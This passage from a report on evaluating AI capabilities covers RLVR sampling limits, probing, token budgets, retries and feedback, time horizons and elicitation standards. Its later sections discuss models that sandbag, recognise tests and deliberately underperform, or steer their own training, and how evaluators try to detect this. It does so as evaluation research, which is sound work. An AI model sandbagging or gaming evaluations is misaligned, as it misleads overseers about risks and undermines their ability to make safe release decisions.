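Other researchers have looked for problems that a model can solve only after training. Wen and colleagues cite two such efforts from 2025. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer than usual and reported new reasoning patterns, though with some loss of pass@k. Yang Chen and colleagues reported a significant improvement in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts.

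*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested individual problems throughout training that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable, including some from a benchmark that was not part of the training. Over the same period, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems, so the overall pass@256 did not show the gains.

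A few of these new successes could be luck. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time, and it could then succeed in a second set of 256 without further training. Luck is a harder explanation to apply to another experiment, in which the researchers trained only on problems that the base model had failed all eight times, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

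*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training a model on problems it can already solve could enable it to solve harder ones. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 12% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

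Whether training created an ability in this case depends on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts, and they defend their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts as practical. Those limits are reasonable for a tester with a fixed budget, but they make the boundary of a model's ability depend partly on how many attempts the tester can run.

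Two papers from November 2026 still reach partly different conclusions about reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours but barely changes its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) agrees that the model's representations hardly change and that it improves mostly on easy problems. But it finds that learning from hard problems can extend what the model solves, while making it forget how to solve some easy ones.

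The evidence now favours a position between the two original ones. Much of RLVR's single-attempt gain comes from making a base model use its better methods more often, and prompts or careful sampling can sometimes produce much of the same gain. Training can also enable a model to solve problems that the base model failed hundreds of times, though after standard training, the problems it can no longer solve may outnumber the new ones it can. Most of the experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many ran for only a few hundred steps, so they are weak evidence about the far larger training runs at leading companies.

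### Answers that a thousand samples miss

Sampling can also fail to bring out something that a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if it was missing. Then they measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranked the candidates:

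$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

The researchers compared several scoring methods. Some used only what a user could observe, such as the probability that the model would write the answer, or the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal signals from other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

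One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 9B overwhelmingly favoured "BMW". Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although that answer appeared in none of the 1,000 samples.

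On average across the three models, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best observable method's, and the gap was much larger for Gemma than for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced a correct answer. In 7.2% of the questions, the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases may be luck, since a probe that ranked answers at random would sometimes put the true one first, especially if there were few different wrong answers. The probe was also given the true answer as one of the options to rank. The result therefore shows that a model can hold information that distinguishes the true answer from its own wrong ones, but not that the model could recall that answer under some other prompt.

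Accuracy would have been considerably higher if the samples had always included the correct answer. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the samples wherever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Drawing more samples would probably have closed little of that gap. On questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral 7B's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers it had already given.

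## Token budgets, retries and feedback in a 2026 UK study

A tester can use more computing power on a problem by drawing many separate samples, by letting the model work longer on one attempt, or by letting it submit an answer, reconsider and submit another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from AISI, measures how much each method raises a score. The team compares testing a model on a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, since a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

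### The set-up

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Both companies have since released stronger ones. The models worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench 2.0, with 86 tasks done through a computer's command line;
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 tasks from real software projects;
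- FrontierMath, with 12 expert-level mathematics problems;
- HealthBench Hard, with 100 medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria;
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 100 expert questions from many fields.

The researchers left out HLE's multiple-choice questions, because a model with many tries could guess the right option. Each model did five runs of every task under each of two feedback conditions, almost 24,000 runs in all. The team also reused earlier AISI cybersecurity data, which covered ten models on 71 exercises similar to Cybench's and five models on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack.

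The team changed three things about the usual way of testing. The first was the token budget, which they set at 5 million tokens per run for HLE, 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million for the rest. An agent uses up the budget faster than its output suggests, because it rereads its conversation at every turn. They estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn.

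The researchers also kept long runs within the amount of text a model can read at once. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, software replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary of them. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended the run if another model judged that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing.

After each submission that did not end the run, the model was invited to refine its answer or "try a substantially different approach". In the no-feedback condition, it was otherwise told only that its answer had been saved. In the feedback condition, it was also told whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer.

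### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. From these records they drew a curve that gives the average score for every budget t:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

Here N is the number of runs, $s_i$ is the best score of run i, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens run i had used when it reached that score. The last term is 1 if the run reached that score within the budget and 0 otherwise. If three of ten runs succeed, after 200,000, 800,000 and 4 million tokens, the curve is at 10% for a budget of 500,000 tokens, 20% for 1 million and 30% for 5 million.

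The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the one the team tested. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
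| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond typical levels would add little to scores on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, the gain was small mainly because the tested budget was only 1.4 times the typical one, and the score was still climbing nearly as steeply as FrontierMath's. The typical figure is also high because it corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

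The two large gains are imprecise because models differed so much. The margins (±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for HLE) are nearly as large as the gains. FrontierMath had only twelve problems, so its 11.7-point gain amounts to 1.4 problems.

### Where the curves level off

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the team compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

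$$g=\frac{S(\text{full budget})-S(\text{half the budget})}{\log_{10}2}$$

The result is a rate of improvement, in points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers called a curve flat if the rate was below 1, meaning that doubling the budget added less than 0.3 points.

By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the cybersecurity exercises were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off on HLE, but only after the typical budget of 64,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

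Two of the five models levelled off on "The Last Ones", probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

A threshold of 0.3 points is very sensitive when there are few runs. Each model had 60 FrontierMath runs in each feedback condition, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and makes the curve count as rising. The results for TerminalBench and HealthBench are more convincing because they were the same for every model.

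A flat curve is also evidence only about this way of using tokens. In the HealthBench conversations, models had no tools and nothing to test an answer against, so they could do little with extra tokens except reread their own replies. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing power helps where a task lets the model search, revise or check its work. They also cite Sprague and colleagues, who found in 2024 that written reasoning helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic problems. If so, models might do almost as well on some medical questions even when they have to answer at once, without writing any reasoning.

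### Newer models and small budgets

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older ones cannot, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the budget. The researchers estimated each effect separately. They counted a task as one a model could solve if it succeeded in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes.

On FrontierMath, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within a model's reach rose by about 63 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. The rise was 49 points on the cybersecurity exercises, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on HLE, but only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench.

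Token savings were less consistent. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a task on the cybersecurity exercises, and about two thirds as many on TerminalBench. FrontierMath and HLE showed no clear change.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests with a small, fixed token budget may increasingly understate what the newest models can do. Suppose an old model and a new one both solve 30% of tasks within 1 million tokens, but with 10 million the old one solves 35% and the new one 50%. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens would find no improvement between the two models.

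Their evidence for this pattern comes from three of the six benchmarks they compared. The rank correlation between a model's release date and how fast its score rose with extra tokens was 0.94 on the cybersecurity exercises, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and 0.20 or less on the other three. The cybersecurity result is based on ten models, but the FrontierMath and TerminalBench results are based on only six each. With six models, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.60 would occur by chance about one time in seven.

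### What a model learns from "incorrect"

The invitation to try a different approach is a prompted option because it suggests a course of action to a model that might otherwise have stopped. Telling the model that its answer was wrong also rules out one answer. Both messages affect which method the model uses next, though neither specifies one.

The hypothetical model from the start of the report shows how large the effect can be. It usually uses method A, which works 10% of the time, and its unprompted success rate is 13.4%. In 81% of attempts it uses A and fails. If it then switches to B, which works 40% of the time, when it is told that its answer is wrong, its success rate rises by 32 percentage points to about 46%, although nobody has mentioned B.

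The table gives the share of runs with a correct first submission and the gain from allowing more submissions. The first figure can be calculated from the published averages. HealthBench scores are continuous, so the team counted a submission as a success if it scored above the median.

| Benchmark | Correct at first submission | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 24% | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
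| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 36% | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 55% | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 56% | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HLE, models finally reached about 33% without feedback, and with feedback they reached 50%, which was double their score at the first submission.

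This difference needs explaining, because a run earned credit if any of its submissions was right, and the model didn't have to identify which one. A model without feedback could have kept submitting new guesses. Instead, models without feedback tended to settle on an answer, and 98% of their HLE runs ended because the model kept repeating itself. Feedback seems to have led models to keep trying other answers. Successful runs on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro took slightly more submissions on average with feedback than without it.

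The no-feedback condition thus measures how often a model gives a right answer at least once when a tester repeatedly asks it to reconsider. That rate is higher than a user who asks once would see, so only the first submission comes close to unprompted performance. It also overstates what a user could rely on after asking repeatedly, because the user would have to pick out the right answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks when the researchers credited only the first or only the last submission. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models generally kept a correct answer once they had one.

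Whether the score with feedback is realistic depends on the task. A programmer can run tests on each version of a program and report the failures, or let the agent run the tests itself. Feedback helped most on HLE, but someone with a question like those in HLE usually cannot tell a model that its answer is wrong without already knowing the right one.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

The team also asked whether a fixed token budget is better used in one long attempt or several short ones. They compared a single run using the whole budget with ten independent runs using a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it (pass@10).

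| Benchmark | One attempt at the full budget | Ten attempts with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

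On the three benchmarks that require tools, one long attempt did better than several shorter ones until the total budget was near its maximum. An agent has to explore a project or set up a calculation before it can solve anything, and if the budget is split among ten agents, each has to repeat that work. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt even at 10 million tokens.

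The comparison probably favours short attempts on HLE and HealthBench, because nearly all unsuccessful long runs on these benchmarks ended when the model repeated itself, with most of the token budget unused. Ten fresh attempts may therefore have used far more tokens in practice than one long attempt.

Grading noise also probably accounts for some of HealthBench's 28-point gain. GPT-4o mini graded the replies, and its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low. That holds for an average, but pass@10 keeps the best of ten scores and so favours replies that the grader overrated. With errors of that size, a reply that deserves 0.30 would pass the threshold of 0.38 about 37% of the time. If the errors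 were independent, at least one of ten such replies would pass 99% of the time. The errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which reduces this effect.

HLE does not have this problem. When checked against the stronger models, the same grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 12% of the right ones, so the HLE scores are, if anything, too low.

### Why the researchers want a curve

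McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound. They used one general-purpose scaffold and simple methods that other testers can copy, and did not try to maximize each model's performance. Agents built for a particular benchmark might do much better, as might methods that adjust how a budget is split between long and short attempts during the work. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) likewise aims for the performance that a moderate amount of effort could achieve. The twelve FrontierMath problems are public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

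Since no single budget is right for every purpose, the team wants evaluators to publish the whole curve. Readers can then see what a model could do for users with different resources, from someone with little money at the low end to a well-funded group at the high end. They can also see whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, which would mean that the final score is not a ceiling. They could not tell this from a single score.

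Current practice falls far short of this. The researchers reviewed 61 publications that described tests on these benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 34 omitted the number of independent runs per task, and 28 omitted the number of answers a model could submit. When two scores from such publications differ, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the test conditions.

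A tester can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by checking which runs had succeeded by each point. This works as long as the model's behaviour does not depend on its budget. A model told it had 10 million tokens might use the first million exploring, and so do worse at that point than it would with a limit of 1 million.

The long runs are still expensive. Five runs at each of the 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks could use up to 15 billion tokens per model. For "The Last Ones", the team lists a cost limit of roughly $80 for runs of up to 100 million tokens. At that rate, the SWE-Bench Pro runs would cost at most $12,000 per model and feedback condition, though prices vary and most runs stop early. The last 14 million tokens of each run's budget added 0.3 points. Testers can't find out that the extra spending was unnecessary without doing it at least once, and they have to check again for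 each new model.

A curve also shows how scores change with only one condition. The scores with and without feedback, or with one attempt and ten, form different curves, so a tester still has to choose the conditions that match the question. The curve with feedback is the right one for testing misuse by experts who can check each answer, but it would be far too high as a forecast of what ordinary users will get.

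### When the tasks run out

If the tasks are too easy for a model, even an unlimited budget cannot show how good it is. METR has had this problem when measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

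METR needed the new tasks because models could solve nearly all the old ones, which left too few failures to show where their ability ended. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's early-2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long people would take instead of timing them.

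Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* suggests also measuring a task's difficulty by the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to finish it, which may be easier to record than the time a person takes unaided.

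The estimates have also become more sensitive to the statistical methods used to produce them. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

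The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also alter the doubling time.

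METR's November update also included open-ended tasks that require judgement, where success is harder to define. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Low scores on such tasks are hard to interpret, because a model might have the judgement but not know what the graders wanted.

### Passing the tests and being useful

Small budgets and easy tasks make models look less able than they are, but a high score can make them look more useful than they are. In March 2026, METR had people who maintain software projects review code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. METR's *Notes* report that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes, although all of them had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. If that share held generally, an agent that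 scored 70% would produce an acceptable change for only about 35% of the problems.

Retries with feedback could widen this gap. An agent can keep submitting code until the tests pass, but if the only feedback is "incorrect", it doesn't learn what a maintainer would object to. McFadyen and colleagues had no one review the code, so their 16-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro may include changes that no project would accept.

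The rejected changes do not prove that the agents were unable to write acceptable ones. METR warns against overestimating how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback", which leaves open how much better they would do with either. Human contributors also have changes sent back, and revise them after reading the comments. To test whether agents can do the same, a tester would have to give them the maintainers' comments and let them revise their changes. The score would again depend on what the comments contained.

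Benchmarks can therefore "both overstate and understate deployed capability", as Kapoor and colleagues write in a paper quoted in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). They blame the preference for tasks that testers can specify exactly and grade automatically, and propose long, messy tasks instead. These would be closer to real work, but they take longer to run and judge, so testers could run fewer of them and would have even less data for drawing a curve.

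## Rules that require evaluators to bring out a model's full ability

To justify releasing a model, a company may have to show that the model cannot do certain things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A low score supports that claim only if the testers brought out nearly everything the model could do. Regulators, government institutes and companies have therefore begun to set standards for elicitation, though most are voluntary.

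### The EU's Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the few most advanced models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the date enforcement would begin.

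The Safety and Security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, defines elicitation as work that systematically enhances a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". Signatories promise to use techniques at the forefront of research to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. The chapter's examples include more computing power, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, evaluators have to

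- match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study;
- give the model the kind of scaffold and tools that it will probably have in use.

Companies also have to give evaluators enough staff and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, the chapter treats at least 20 working days as appropriate. Some attackers could take longer. The chapter's rules on protecting models from theft describe outside groups with the skills of about ten experienced security professionals, several months to work and up to €1 million. To match such a group in 20 days, evaluators would need more people or better access.

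Signatories must also define risk levels by what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. A decision to release a model under the Code therefore usually includes a claim about what the model cannot do. The company must add a safety margin for under-elicitation and other uncertainties, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

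The company reports all this to the EU's AI Office, including how it elicited the model's abilities and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to reveal many problems. If a model refused to try in 10% of runs, five samples would contain no refusals 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and companies must usually bring in independent evaluators. But the chapter gives no figure for the safety margin and no test of whether the elicitation was good enough.

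### What developers say they do

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and say what the company will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of its members' practices, describes three common ways to argue that a model falls short of such a threshold:

- it scores lower than an older model that the developer has already judged safe;
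- it lacks a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work;
- people who use it do no better in a simulated attack than people who do not.

Weak elicitation distorts a comparison between a new model and an older one unless it lowers both scores by the same amount. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that a small token budget can lower newer models' scores more than older models' scores, so a new model could look no more capable than its predecessor even if it is more capable.

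The Forum lists checking whether a low score comes from refusals or sandbagging as a common good practice, which is weaker than a promise to do it. Companies' reports also vary in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' models against the Code's elicitation rules. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and success rates over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. METR's example framework (2025), which draws on the Code, goes further by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, safety margins and evaluations at set points during development, but it is a template that companies do not have to follow.

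### METR's guidelines

In 2024, METR published guidelines that tell evaluators what to do when a model fails. They sort failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, the model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others. For example, a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

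Evaluators first work on a development set of tasks, improving the model's training, prompts and scaffold until they have dealt with the main causes of failure. They then run the model on a separate test set. They can fix a spurious failure and repeat the run, or count it as a success. Real failures remain in the results if the evaluators have already honestly tried to fix problems of that kind.

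Suppose an agent completes 20 of 50 test tasks, and 8 of its 30 failures are refusals or crashes. If the evaluators count those 8 as successes, they report a success rate of 56% instead of 40%. This may overstate what the agent can do, but overstating is the safer error when the evaluation is meant to rule out a danger.

METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluators tailored their methods to the development tasks. Many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the score, someone may be gaming the evaluation. METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, and possibly on a password-locked one.

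At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one, which is the most useful check because it could prove the declaration wrong. A "real" failure means only that these evaluators found no obvious fix, and METR acknowledges that a better scaffold might eliminate the failure.

METR published the guidelines before it had run a full evaluation with this method, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It labels the collection that includes them version 0.1.

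### The UK protocol and its international successor

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's own researchers. The researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of development and report both failed and successful attempts. They also consider how well different kinds of attacker could elicit a model's abilities, since an amateur may lack the computing power to run a team of agents or the expertise to judge the answers.

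The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this protocol in *Best Practice* (2026). This network of government AI institutes has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. The document suggests dividing a benchmark into a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It also draws on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened that draft for comment until March 2026.

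The separate evaluation set keeps testers from overstating accuracy by reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt's true accuracy is 50%. Chance alone moves each score by about 5 points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%. On new questions, that prompt would average 50%. Setting questions aside also makes the final score less precise. With only 25 questions left for the evaluation, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

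The network's document notes that evaluators do not always aim to elicit the upper limit of a model's ability. To learn how a customer service model will behave, they should elicit what it would do in that job. The document leaves agents and the interpretation of results to other guidance, so it does not say when a low score is good enough evidence of safety.

### From a score to an upper bound

Treating an elicited score as the most a model could do requires assumptions about both the users and the model. If the testers have at least as much skill, time, money and access as the people who might misuse the model, those people are unlikely to get more out of it than the testers did. A team of 100 full-time specialists could plausibly stand in for lone terrorists, but not for every programmer on the internet.

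The comparison may also soon go out of date if someone publishes a better scaffold. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests with that scaffold and restrict access if the results are worrying.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that evaluators could assess misuse this way in principle, but think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or abilities. Evaluators have some advantages over misusers, such as fine-tuning and access to versions without safety training. They lose those advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, and a government may have more resources than any evaluator.

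A model may also do better in use than in testing because, during the tests, it sandbagged, avoided harmful tasks or answered as a typical person would instead of doing its best. Training a version that complies with every request would probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, since it would appear on many training tasks. Sandbagging on a few important tests might never appear in such training, so the developer would have to argue that the model is not sandbagging or train it on the dangerous task itself.

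A model that fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same type would arouse suspicion, as would one that breaks a steady trend of improvement. These signs are less useful for unfamiliar tasks, where nobody knows what score to expect. Training on the task works only if

- the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test tasks;
- the training gives underperformance a worse score than the model's best work;
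- the training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

Each condition can fail. Suppose a developer has ten tasks about evading oversight, trains the model on five chosen at random, and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that task is in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. Using the same tasks for training and testing would avoid that problem, but the model might then learn the skill from the training.

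### Strategies that nobody would demonstrate

The condition about scoring is hard to meet when a model's best strategy is one no person would suggest. Demonstrations teach the model to work as people do, which may be worse than how it would work on its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training them to imitate the experts might have made them check less and perform worse.

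This is the same problem as with the unnamed method C at the start of the report, except that here no specialist would think of the method either. Reinforcement learning may also miss it if there are too many possible strategies to search or people cannot tell which result is better. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that could discover a new type of security flaw. Nobody can train the model on examples of that type because nobody knows about it yet.

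Hubinger, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, worries more about interference by the model. Hubinger defines a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying, much as Harding and Sharadin define capability, and lists what evaluators must assume for each way of testing:

| Test | Assumption | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | The model does not game the evaluation | It recognises the test and gives poor answers |
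| Reinforcement learning on the task | The model does not avoid the successful behaviour | It never succeeds, so there is nothing to reward |
| Fine-tuning on examples of the same kind as the test | The model cannot steer its own training | It arranges to fail if training changes its goals |

Hubinger thinks a model would find it very difficult to steer its own training, and so would trust fine-tuning on matching examples until models are well beyond human ability. But fine-tuning can also fail without deliberate interference from the model. For example, poor demonstrations limited how well it worked on password-locked models.

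For tasks that people can grade but not demonstrate well, Hubinger suggests fine-tuning on weak examples first and then using reinforcement learning. To fail deliberately, a model would have to know which tasks people could demonstrate. This combination often brought out the locked ability in password-locked models, but researchers already knew how to recognise that ability.

### What a run of failures can rule out

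Even with perfect elicitation, a limited number of attempts leaves rare successes undetected. If a model succeeds with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance of no successes in n attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no successes in 300 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 300 attempts would produce no successes 99.7% of the time, but a million uses would produce about ten successes. A tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000.

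The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble real use. Ten attempts with each of 30 prompts make 300 attempts, but if success depends almost entirely on the prompt, they provide little more information than 30 attempts would, so the limit is about 10%. If an attacker finds a much better prompt than any of the 30, the calculation gives no limit on the attacker's success rate.

Rare successes matter more when the potential harm is severe. A model that provides an insulting joke ten times in a million uses is a nuisance, but the same number of usable plans for a biological weapon could be catastrophic. An attacker who can recognise a success can keep trying until one occurs, so a low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to.

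### When finite tests can certify a capability

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines what a tester can guarantee about a model's performance on a whole family of tasks after testing it on only some of them. The paper assumes that the model stays fixed and that the tester knows the family of tasks but can see only the model's graded responses.

Under these assumptions, random samples are enough to estimate average performance, however the model works inside. If a tester wants the average in m different settings, the number of tests depends on how much the settings overlap. The tester can draw tasks from one shared pool and give each result a different weight for each setting. Let $p_i(z)$ be the share of task z in setting i, and $q(z)$ its share in the pool. The measure of overlap is

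$$V=\min_q\max_i\sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2$$

and the number of tests needed is at most proportional to

$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the error that the tester will accept and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

For example, suppose 80% of one hospital's questions are about drugs and 20% are about billing, and another hospital has the reverse. A tester can use one pool split evenly between the two topics. A drug question then counts 1.6 times for the first hospital and 0.4 times for the second. V is only 0.36, so one shared test serves both hospitals well. If a hundred settings had no tasks in common, V would be 99, and sharing a test would save nothing.

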